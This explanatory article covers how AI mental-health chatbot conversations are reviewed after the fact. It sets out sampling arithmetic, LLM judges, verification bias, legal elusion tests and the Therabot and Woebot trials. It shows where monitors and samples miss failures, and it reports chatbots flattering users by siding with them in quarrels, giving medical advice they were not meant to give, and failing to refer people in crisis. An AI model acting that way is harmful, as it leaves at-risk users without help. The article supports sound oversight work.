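# What sampled clinician review of AI-mediated support conversations catches and misses

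## How support conversations are reviewed after the fact

In asynchronous review, a clinician or other trained reader goes through a conversation about distress or mental health after it has ended. The readers are mostly psychologists, social workers or specially trained staff, and on digital services they usually work from a transcript. In live supervision, a supervisor follows the conversation as it happens and can step in. Services use asynchronous review because they hold more conversations than their clinicians could watch live. Most also hold more than their clinicians could read afterward, so someone has to choose which transcripts to review. The sampling rate is the share of all conversations that a human reviewer reads.

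### The services and their scale

Some companies build chatbots specifically for mental health, such as Ash, made by Slingshot AI in New York. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Alison Darcy says that Woebot, an earlier chatbot she founded, engaged with more than 1.5 million people. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients an AI coach to use between sessions. People also discuss their problems with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. On text therapy platforms, a licensed therapist writes the replies, though software may scan messages for signs of danger or suggest wording.

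People reach crisis lines by phone, chat or text. The US congressional auditor GAO describes one of them, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, as a network of independent centres that answer people in suicidal crisis or emotional distress. The Lifeline has received more than 600,000 contacts a month over the past year, and often near or above 700,000 since late 2025, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

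An AI-mediated support conversation is one in which AI writes the replies, suggests them, or decides which messages a human sees. This includes some services where people write every reply. Nancy Lublin, who founded the US service Crisis Text Line, explained in an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020) that an algorithm ordered incoming texters by severity. A volunteer with about 30 hours of training then answered, while paid supervisors watched every conversation live. A phone line with no such software falls outside the definition, but much of the evidence on how well review works comes from phone lines and should be applied to AI with caution.

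In February 2026, 10% of US adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the figure at 19.2% for Americans aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of these young people had told no one that they used chatbots this way, so the transcript may be the only place where their distress shows.

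Having clinicians read every conversation soon becomes impractical. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports 352,649 conversations with Grow Therapy's coach over roughly ten months, or more than 1,100 a day. (Three of the five authors work for the company and a fourth advises it.) At ten minutes each, reading them all would take nearly 200 hours of clinician time every day.

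### One conversation, step by step

Owen, an invented user, talks to a mental health chatbot on weeknights. On a Tuesday at 11.40 p.m. he writes that he has slept badly since his divorce. About twenty messages later he adds that he has found a new home for his dog, and that things will soon be easier for everyone. The chatbot praises him for the care he has taken over the dog and offers a breathing exercise. He logs off a little after midnight.

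Every later step depends on Owen having typed the thought, because no reader could have found it otherwise. Users also write in ways that make sense only to someone who knows the background. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ash led from Slingshot AI, describes a user who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not respond, but the chatbot, which is a separate model, responded with crisis resources.

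The next step is the risk flag, which marks a message or conversation that may show suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another danger. On Ash, one model quickly picks out possibly risky messages and a slower language model checks them. If the second model confirms the risk, a banner with crisis resources appears. On Grow Therapy's coach, a second language model assesses each message in context, and a serious concern pauses the conversation. Owen's remark about the dog contains no word for death, so a filter that checks each message on its own could easily miss it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that a conversation may look benign unless one knows what the user wrote in an earlier one. To address this, OpenAI uses short "safety summaries" that carry the relevant facts forward for a limited time. Flags can also be false alarms.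 Clinicians at Grow Therapy found that the safety system was sending users with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need.

Suppose the live filter passes Owen's message, but a slower program that scores whole transcripts overnight flags the conversation at 3 a.m. The conversation joins a queue, where it can wait too long or never reach a reader. What counts as a flag can also depend on the length of the queue. In their first batch of Ash transcripts, Stamatis and colleagues ran an automated check four times on each conversation, and clinicians read every conversation that the check flagged at least once and the live classifier had missed. For the second batch they required three flags out of four, because the looser rule had produced more false alarms than clinicians could keep up with.

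A psychologist opens Owen's transcript on Wednesday afternoon. She may skim past his remark about the dog, or not have the earlier conversations that would show why it matters. If she notices it, she still has to decide how serious it is, and competent reviewers differ on such judgments. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that when the company had clinicians judge chatbot replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

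If the reviewer decides that Owen is in danger, someone has to write to him, tell his therapist or call emergency services. Grow Therapy can alert a treating clinician because each client has one. An anonymous app may have only an email address, so even a correct judgement may not get the user any help.

The last step is feedback to the service. The psychologist reports that the chatbot praised a possible warning sign, and engineers change the chatbot's instructions or the filter's threshold. If they treat the case as a one-off, the next user who writes something similar may get the same response. In an example from Scult and colleagues, reviewers noticed that the coach kept taking the client's side in quarrels with other people. The team traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the model could use, reduced that amount, and measured an improvement.

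Owen's case is a missed escalation, meaning that the conversation called for crisis resources, human contact or emergency help that was not provided. Studies often count something narrower. Stamatis and colleagues count a conversation as a false negative when clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither the banner nor the chatbot provided crisis resources. In one of their false negatives, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting another person but gave no hotline number. The same rule counts it as a success when a hotline number is shown to someone who needed a person to call them. Two readers can apply the rule to a transcript and agree, but it sets a low bar for help.

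### How transcripts reach a reader, and why

In full review, a person reads every conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites two examples. A physician must rate each reply from Alan Health's chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. Staff monitored all replies from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contacted patients when a reply was inappropriate or a safety concern arose. In random-sample review, conversations are selected by chance. Stamatis and colleagues randomly selected 600 of 20,000 Ash conversations for review by clinicians who could not see how the software had assessed them.

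In flag-triggered review, reviewers read only the conversations that software or staff have marked as risky. Woebot relied heavily on this method. The app told users that no human would read their words in real time, and staff later reviewed transcripts that its language detection had flagged. Darcy reports that the company detected no serious adverse events. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company found events through those transcripts, users' own reports and follow-up surveys, so it would have missed an event if the user set off no flag and reported nothing.

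At Grow Therapy, software scores every conversation and clinicians read a subset. The subset prioritizes safety events and over-represents low-scoring or unusually long conversations. Clinicians also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline for checking the scores.

The right review method depends on whether the goal is to rescue a particular user or to measure the service, including how often it fails, how it fails, and whether last month's fix worked. To rescue a user, reviewers must open the right transcript quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a flag-triggered review designed for this. An adult user nominates a friend or relative, who must accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small trained team reviews the situation and may send the contact a brief notice without any chat details.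 OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If a user hasn't nominated anyone, the team has no contact to notify, but ChatGPT still points the user to helplines.

A psychologist who reads the chatbot's poor Tuesday-night reply to Owen on Wednesday afternoon can record the failure as accurately as she could have that night. But the fourteen hours in between may have been the ones that mattered for Owen. She can still write to him, which may do some good, but it isn't an emergency response. Accurate measurement depends much more on how the transcripts were chosen than on when someone reads them. The 600 Ash conversations were 3% of those in the study. This sample is the soundest part of the work as a basis for estimating how the service treats everyone in the study, but relying on it to find users in danger would have left the other 97% of conversations unread.

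Scult and colleagues similarly distinguish their live safety monitor, which handles single conversations as they happen, from later review, which assesses whether the system works across thousands of them. In practice the two overlap. Many of the low-scoring conversations that reached Grow Therapy's clinicians had already triggered the live monitor, leaving the clinicians to judge whether it had intervened appropriately.

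### Machine judges and the arithmetic of flags

The overnight program in Owen's story is an LLM judge, a large language model that labels or scores conversations. It receives a transcript and written criteria, and returns a verdict such as "possible suicidal thoughts" or "poor empathy". It is usually separate from the model that talks to the user, and it can work through every transcript a service holds. Crisis centres use software for the same reason. They can review only a small share of contacts by hand, according to *Increased practice simulations and feedback results in stronger 988 counselor performance*, a page from ReflexAI, which sells such tools. One 988 centre in Washington State now has software assess all of its contacts.

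An automated judge's ratings need to be checked against people's. At Grow Therapy, clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the judge had flagged as in unflagged ones, so the flag does help direct them to poor conversations. But we can't tell from this ratio how many poor conversations remain in the much larger unflagged group.

The Ash sample allows a fuller check because clinicians read both flagged and unflagged conversations. With a threshold of three runs out of four, the judge's flags compare with the clinicians' findings as follows.

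| | Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Clinicians found neither | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Judge did not flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The base rate is how common the event is among all conversations, here 6 in 600, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a flag or reviewer catches, here 6 out of 6, or 100%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 6 out of 11, or about 55%. The sensitivity figure is based on six people's conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. If clinicians had read only the eleven flagged transcripts, they could not have filled in the row for unflagged ones, and the sensitivity would have been a guess, prone to an error called verification bias.

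Positive predictive value falls as the event becomes rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the same judge worked on a service where 15 conversations in 10,000 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It would flag all 15, along with about 84 others, so roughly six flags in seven would be false. These conversations may well be about this rare on general chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The company describes the same trade-off between "precision" (positive predictive value) and "recall" (sensitivity), in which it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

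### What counts as a catch

To "catch" something in review can mean noticing that the user is at risk, noticing that the reply was bad, or changing what happens next. It is not always clear which of these a published figure counts.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. When Brewster and colleagues tested chatbots on simulated teenagers, they scored recognising the need for a human professional separately from referral. *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* (Science News) reports that general chatbots gave no suitable referral in about a quarter of those conversations. A chatbot can also respond badly when the user is not at risk. The Grow Therapy clients whose coach sided with them in every quarrel may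 not have been in any danger, and a reviewer who looked only for suicide risk would have passed those transcripts.

It is harder to tell whether a review changed what happened next, because most of the evidence lies outside the transcript. The psychologist who reads Owen's conversation can mark the warning sign and the poor reply, and the service will count both as catches in its statistics. To learn whether her review helped Owen, someone would have to find out whether her message reached him and what he did then.

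## What a sample can and cannot detect

Owen's transcript reached a psychologist because software flagged it. A random sample would probably have missed it, but could still have included someone else's conversation in which the chatbot made the same mistake. Calculating the probability of that requires only school algebra.

### The chance of seeing any failure

Call p the share of all conversations that contain a failure, such as a missed escalation. A random transcript is free of failures with probability 1 − p. Two random transcripts are both free of them with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n transcripts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the sample contains at least one failure, so the chance of seeing one is

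1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000 and clinicians read a sample of 1,000 transcripts. The chance that the sample contains no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5% chance that it contains at least one. For a 95% chance, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 transcripts.

| Transcripts read | Failure in 1 of 100 | Failure in 1 of 1,000 | Failure in 1 of 10,000 |
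|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Reading 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours and might turn up only a few examples. The formula also assumes that readers recognise every failure in the sample. If they miss three in ten, they need about 43,000 transcripts.

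The number of transcripts read matters much more than the sampling rate. A small service that reads 5% of its 2,000 conversations has read 100. A large one that reads 0.1% of a million has read 1,000, so it can estimate its failure rate much more precisely.

The number of people affected, however, grows with the size of the service. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the volume of use, as a first approximation that treats each reply as independent. At one failure per 10,000 conversations, the 352,649 conversations with Grow Therapy's coach would include about 35 failures. A service with ten million conversations would have about 1,000 failures, but a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would still probably contain none.

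### What a clean sample rules out

When failures are much rarer than one in n, a sample of n conversations nearly always contains none. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a result can't distinguish a tiny probability from one billions of times smaller. It still sets an upper bound on the failure rate.

To find the ceiling, ask how high p could be before a clean sample became a surprise, and take "surprise" to mean a chance of 5%. That gives the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

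p ≈ 3/n

If n independent observations include no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. It applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation is close even in small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

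If a service's clinicians read 1,000 random transcripts and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate in the example above. A rate that high would mean more than 1,000 failures in 352,649 conversations.

But the bound is a poor estimate of the actual rate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn against using it as one in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Their example is an injection that radiologists give before a scan. The old product causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old product's risk, but nobody would conclude that the new product is twelve times worse. They instead assume that the new product probably resembles the old one, which gives a best estimate of 0.022% and a 95% chance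 that the risk is below 0.11%.

Using the high figure isn't always cautious either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was set at the rule-of-three bound, but 5.3% if it was set at the best estimate.

A chatbot company could reason in the same way from the failure rate of its previous version, but the answer is reliable only if the new version behaves like the old one. A company that has just replaced the underlying model has little basis for assuming that. The rule of three is cruder but doesn't require this assumption.

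### Failures per conversation and failures per person at risk

An escalation can be missed only in a conversation that needed one, and most don't. In the random sample of Ash transcripts, clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1%. If another service has the same rate, 1,000 random transcripts will include about ten that show how its chatbot responds to people in danger.

Suppose the clinicians find no missed escalations in the 1,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 0.3% of all conversations. Missed escalations can occur only in the 1% of conversations that are at risk, so the bound for that group is 30%. (The rule of three is slightly inaccurate with only ten at-risk conversations, and the exact bound is 26%.) A company could truthfully report that more than 99.7% of its conversations contained no missed escalation while its chatbot failed a quarter of the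 people who needed help. Even if the chatbot never offered crisis resources, 99% of its conversations would contain no missed escalation.

To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% of at-risk conversations, clinicians would need to review about 300 of those conversations and find no failures. They would have to read about 30,000 random transcripts to find that many if 1 in 100 conversations were at risk, and about 200,000 if only 15 in 10,000 were. At that lower rate, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 22% chance of containing no at-risk conversations.

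Content moderation has the same problem. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments, about 6% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly, mainly because most were harmless, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They argue that where EU law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their moderation software, platforms should report precision and recall (positive predictive value and sensitivity).

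### Why flagged transcripts are not enough

Reading flagged transcripts lets clinicians find more at-risk people for the same effort, but it can't measure how many the flag misses. Suppose software flags 3,000 of a service's 100,000 conversations, and clinicians read all 3,000 and confirm that 600 are at risk. They still don't know how many of the other 97,000 are at risk.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
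|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, and clinicians read them | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged, and nobody reads them | unknown | unknown | 97,000 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 600 out of 3,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is 600 divided by all the at-risk conversations, including any the flag missed among the 97,000. If the flag missed 30, its sensitivity is 95%; if it missed 400, 60%; and if it missed 1,400, 30%. The clinicians' queue is the same in all three cases, so reading it more carefully can't show which is true. Calculating sensitivity from only the transcripts that clinicians had read would give 600 out of 600, a perfect score produced by the most extreme form of verification bias.

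In medicine, doctors usually check at least a few patients whose test was negative, so the bias is milder but still large. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

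The usual correction scales each group's result up to the group's full size. If 50 of 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it. If 5 of 40 biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans probably have it. On these estimates, the scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction depends on a few patients. If there had been one missed cancer among the 40 biopsies, rather than five missed cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have cut it to 70%.

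The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to be ill than those who didn't. This assumption can easily fail in support services. If staff open an unflagged transcript because the user complained or a therapist was worried, that transcript isn't typical of the 97,000. Cronin and Vickers suggest checking a random sample of people who tested negative. They note that in medicine this means procedures, and possibly complications, for people with no sign of disease. Reading an unflagged transcript carries no such physical risk, but it takes clinician time and reduces the user's privacy.

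### The elusion test

Lawyers have argued about this kind of sample for years. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents from collections that can run to millions. Keyword searches or software pick out the likely ones, and lawyers call the rest the null set. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the null set to estimate elusion, the share of its documents that are relevant.

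In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a drug company objected that such a test would be expensive and burdensome. The federal court in northern Illinois found the test reasonable, because any search misses some relevant documents and sampling the null set shows roughly how many. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which is about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes practitioners' "odd fixation" on the number 2,399.

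Suppose clinicians read 2,400 of the 97,000 unflagged conversations in the example and find ten at-risk ones. Scaled up, that suggests the flag missed about 400, for a sensitivity of 60%. With only ten cases, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 76%. If they found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on misses at about 120, and sensitivity would be at least 83%. Either result is more useful than the "unknown" in the table.

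However, the two-point margin of error is misleading here. Two percent of 97,000 is 1,940 conversations, more than three times as many as the flag caught. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes sellers and promoters of review software for implying that a sample with a stated margin will estimate recall to within the same margin, which it won't. Low elusion can also mislead. In the example it is only 0.4%, yet the flag missed four in ten at-risk conversations.

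In 2023, Favro ruled on a disputed elusion test in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* as special master, a court-appointed expert. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The other side then proposed a new search term, which turned up 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. By the time of the ruling, the null set had grown to about 660,000 documents, and at a rate of 0.08% it would contain roughly 530 relevant ones. Favro took the 28 missed documents as a reason to doubt the test.

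The numbers don't support that doubt. The sample covered 0.4% of the null set, so it had about an 89% chance of containing none of those 28 documents. With only two finds, the number of missed documents could plausibly have been anywhere from 70 to 2,000. Favro was still right to order further searching. The sample gave a rough idea of how many documents the search had missed, and the new search term found some of those documents. A service that wants to find particular users and know how many it is missing needs both methods too.

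### Stratified samples and their weights

Reviewers sample one group of documents in the elusion test, while in stratified sampling they divide the whole collection into groups, or strata, and take a random sample from each. They can read more from the groups where they expect to learn most, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

Suppose the service has 100,000 conversations and can't read all 3,000 that were flagged. Clinicians read a random 500 of the flagged conversations and find 100 at risk, then read 2,400 unflagged ones and find ten. Pooling the two samples gives 110 out of 2,900, an apparent base rate of 3.8%. That rate is too high because flagged conversations make up 17% of the sample but only 3% of the service's conversations. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents six (3,000 divided by 500), and each unflagged one represents about forty. Weighting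 them accordingly gives an estimate of 600 plus about 400 at-risk conversations in 100,000, or 1%. A service that reads mostly its worst-scoring transcripts, as Grow Therapy does, would make the same kind of error if it reported the unweighted share as typical.

A protocol from the same Illinois court, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), sets out the method. When a party has used software to exclude documents, its sample has three parts: 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that a human reader marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. An expert reads all 3,000 in one mixed batch, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had coded it. To estimate recall, the party then scales up the number of relevant documents found in each part to the size of the group it was drawn from.

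The mixing guards against a weakness of the plain elusion test. A reader who knows that software has already cleared every document may expect to find nothing and read less carefully. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also recommends sampling from all three groups, because an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. The court's protocol treats a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not as proof of one, because the content of the missed documents also matters. In support conversations, too, a flag that catches 80% of cases may miss the most urgent ones.

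Wei and colleagues tested how much stratification reduces the amount of reading. They used a language model to score the comments that their keyword filter let through, then grouped the comments by score. They read a few from each group before concentrating on the groups where the labels varied most. The best version needed up to half as many human labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide what counts as toxic.

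In their test, however, 4.1% of the comments that got through were toxic, while only 0.4% of unflagged conversations in the example here are at risk. To estimate a share that small to within a fifth of its value, clinicians would have to read about 23,000 random transcripts. Halving that would still leave more than 11,000. Because of the heavy weights, each at-risk conversation that clinicians find in the unflagged group also adds about forty to the estimate, so one disputed judgment can shift the result noticeably.

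### One counsellor's faults and a shared model's faults

The formulas so far treat each transcript as an independent draw. That holds if reviewers pick transcripts at random from the whole service, but they often pick people or places first. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a Swedish study that selected 28 of the country's 72 acute hospitals and then random patient records from them. Its researchers expected preventable harm in about 5% of admissions and calculated that 2,000 admissions would estimate this to within one percentage point. If records from the same hospital resemble one another, the estimate will be less precise than it would be with 2,000 independent records.

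On a crisis line, the cluster is usually the counsellor. Suppose a line has 100 counsellors who take equal numbers of calls, and one of them never asks about suicide. That counsellor takes 1% of the calls, so a random sample of 100 calls from the whole line has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If a supervisor instead picks five counsellors at random and reviews 20 calls from each, the total is still 100 calls, but the chance of including the counsellor at fault is only 5%. If none of those calls shows the fault, the rule of three would give a bound of 3%, but that would be wrong because the supervisor has sampled only five counsellors. On that evidence, up to 45% of counsellors could have the same fault.

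Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls reviewed per counsellor and ρ measures how alike one counsellor's calls are. ρ is 0 if a counsellor's calls are no more alike than calls from different counsellors, and 1 if either all of a counsellor's calls have the same fault or none do. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the number of independent calls that would provide the same information. With 20 calls per counsellor, 100 calls provide as much information as five independent calls if ρ is 1, and as much as about 51 if ρ is 0.05. Repeated conversations with one user also form clusters, on chatbots as well as crisis lines.

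A counsellor's fault affects only the people who reach that counsellor, and training or dismissal can end it. When every user talks to the same model, a fault can recur with anyone who triggers it, which can make review easier. Suppose a chatbot offers only a breathing exercise whenever someone writes that they are a burden to others, and 2% of conversations include such a remark. A random sample of 150 transcripts then has a 95% chance of containing an example, and one repair can correct the fault for every user.

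If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one conversation in 100,000, the advantage disappears, because a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. Yet a service with a million conversations a day would repeat the mistake about ten times daily, each time with a different person. A clean sample also applies only to the model version that produced it. After an update, the count of clean transcripts has to restart unless there is good reason to think the relevant behaviour hasn't changed.

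Engineers can send the same message to a model thousands of times and count the bad replies, a test that is impossible with counsellors. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to study failures too rare for ordinary tests. They gave each message its own probability of drawing out an unwanted reply, so the detection formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of the risk often came from the few messages with the highest probabilities. They fitted a trend to the ten riskiest messages in a small test to forecast the risk in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 messages to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

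More recent methods save effort in other ways. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, let a model begin many replies and then use more computing on those that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with failures as rare as one in a billion, where generating replies and counting the failures would take too much computing.

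These methods need an automatic way to recognise a failure, since no clinician could read that many replies. They also depend on the choice of test messages. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that test messages come from the same mix as real ones, but people in distress write things no tester would think of. The Ash user's code of shapes and colours was private to one person, so almost any test set or random sample would miss it.

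## Trials in which clinicians reviewed every AI conversation

Judging what a sample would miss requires knowing the total number of failures. A few trials of AI chatbots come close to providing that count because staff read everything the chatbot wrote. This was possible because each trial had only about a hundred chatbot users.

### Therabot

Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College that composes its own replies and draws on cognitive behavioural therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it on 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got the chatbot and 104 went on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. Symptoms fell further in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group.

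Users sent an average of 260 messages each. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

Staff in the Therabot trial read the chatbot's messages after users had received them. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, which summarises the trial's methods, explains that trained staff supervised all replies "post-transmission" and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate. Such contact would have been unnecessary if staff had stopped bad replies before they were sent. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, wrongly says that a human reviewed every message before the user received it.

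Nick Jacobson, the trial's senior author, describes the same order of events in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?* For the first half of the trial, he read every message to and from the chatbot, usually within about an hour, and colleagues were reading too. The review was asynchronous but fast enough to help the person who had written the message.

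Therabot also had a live safeguard, which Hepburn describes in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. A model screened for signs of crisis and, when it detected them, displayed a flashing button linked to emergency and crisis lines. A member of the care team then called or texted the user while the chatbot continued the conversation. The model sometimes flagged people who were discussing death but did not intend to act on their thoughts.

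Jacobson says that Therabot gave appropriate support in crises and that staff contacted users to make sure they had more help, so the 15 safety interventions are not a count of the chatbot's failures. The 13 corrections are a better guide to how often Therabot made mistakes.

Those corrections also show that reading every conversation can catch problems that a flag for suicidal language would miss. The team had spent two years before the trial trying to provoke unsafe replies, for example by asking for help with weight loss or debating the ethics of suicide. They didn't anticipate that users would describe symptoms of sexually transmitted infections and ask how to treat them. Therabot answered as if it were a doctor. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but the chatbot was not supposed to give medical advice, so the team told those users to see a physician.

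Once Therabot is in general use, Jacobson plans less oversight than in the trials. He doesn't expect to read every message, and flags would mark the conversations that people need to see. The team can now design a flag for medical advice because someone found it by reading conversations where nobody expected it.

### What a 5% sample would have found

At 260 messages each, the 106 users sent roughly 27,000 messages. The 28 interventions amount to about one per thousand messages. Suppose that each intervention traces to a single message, and that the staff had read a random 5% of messages instead of all of them.

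Each of the 28 messages then has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the sample would include an average of 28 × 0.05, or 1.4, of them. The chance that it includes none is 0.95²⁸, or 24%. Statisticians call this random selection from a known set of events "thinning". The calculation uses the same arithmetic as the detection formula but starts from a count instead of an assumed failure rate.

A reviewer who wanted to estimate the total would multiply whatever the sample contained by 20.

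| Interventions in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 24% | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 20 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 |
| 3 | 11% | 60 |
| 4 or more | 5% | 80 or more |

The estimate is correct on average, but it can never equal the true figure of 28, and about one time in six it is at least double that. For the 13 corrections alone, there is a 51% chance that the sample contains none, in which case the researchers could have finished the trial without learning that their chatbot gave medical advice.

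A larger sample helps with that problem. Reading about 10% of messages would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 28, and reading 21% would do the same for the 13 corrections. But staff would have to read 99.8% of messages to have a 95% chance of including all 28 and so finding every user who needed a call.

In practice, reviewers would read whole conversations, because a reply often makes sense only in context. If staff had picked five users at random, about 5% of the group, and read all their conversations, the chance of missing every intervention would depend on how many users were involved. It would be 21% if the 28 interventions involved 28 different users, and 49% if they involved 14 users twice each.

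### Woebot's generative trial

Woebot Health, the company behind the earlier chatbot Woebot, also had people read all the AI-generated text in a trial, but for a different purpose. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the app over two weeks in October and November 2023. The researchers gave 81 adults a version that used a language model and 79 a version with scripted replies. All the study's authors worked for Woebot Health.

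During the trial, software checked everything users typed for signs that they might harm themselves or others. It withheld any such message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. It flagged 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the scripted group, nearly all of them only once. The company recorded no serious adverse events and attributed no adverse events of any kind to the app.

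After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled any disagreements. A reply failed if it gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. None of the replies failed, but the readers noted four that were undesirable. Three came from one session in which the app answered a user in Spanish. In the fourth, a user had said only that they felt "hungover", and the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

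With no failures in 2,207 replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 740. But the replies went to only 81 people and were not independent, as the Spanish session shows. If failures depended entirely on the user, the upper bound would be 3.7% of users.

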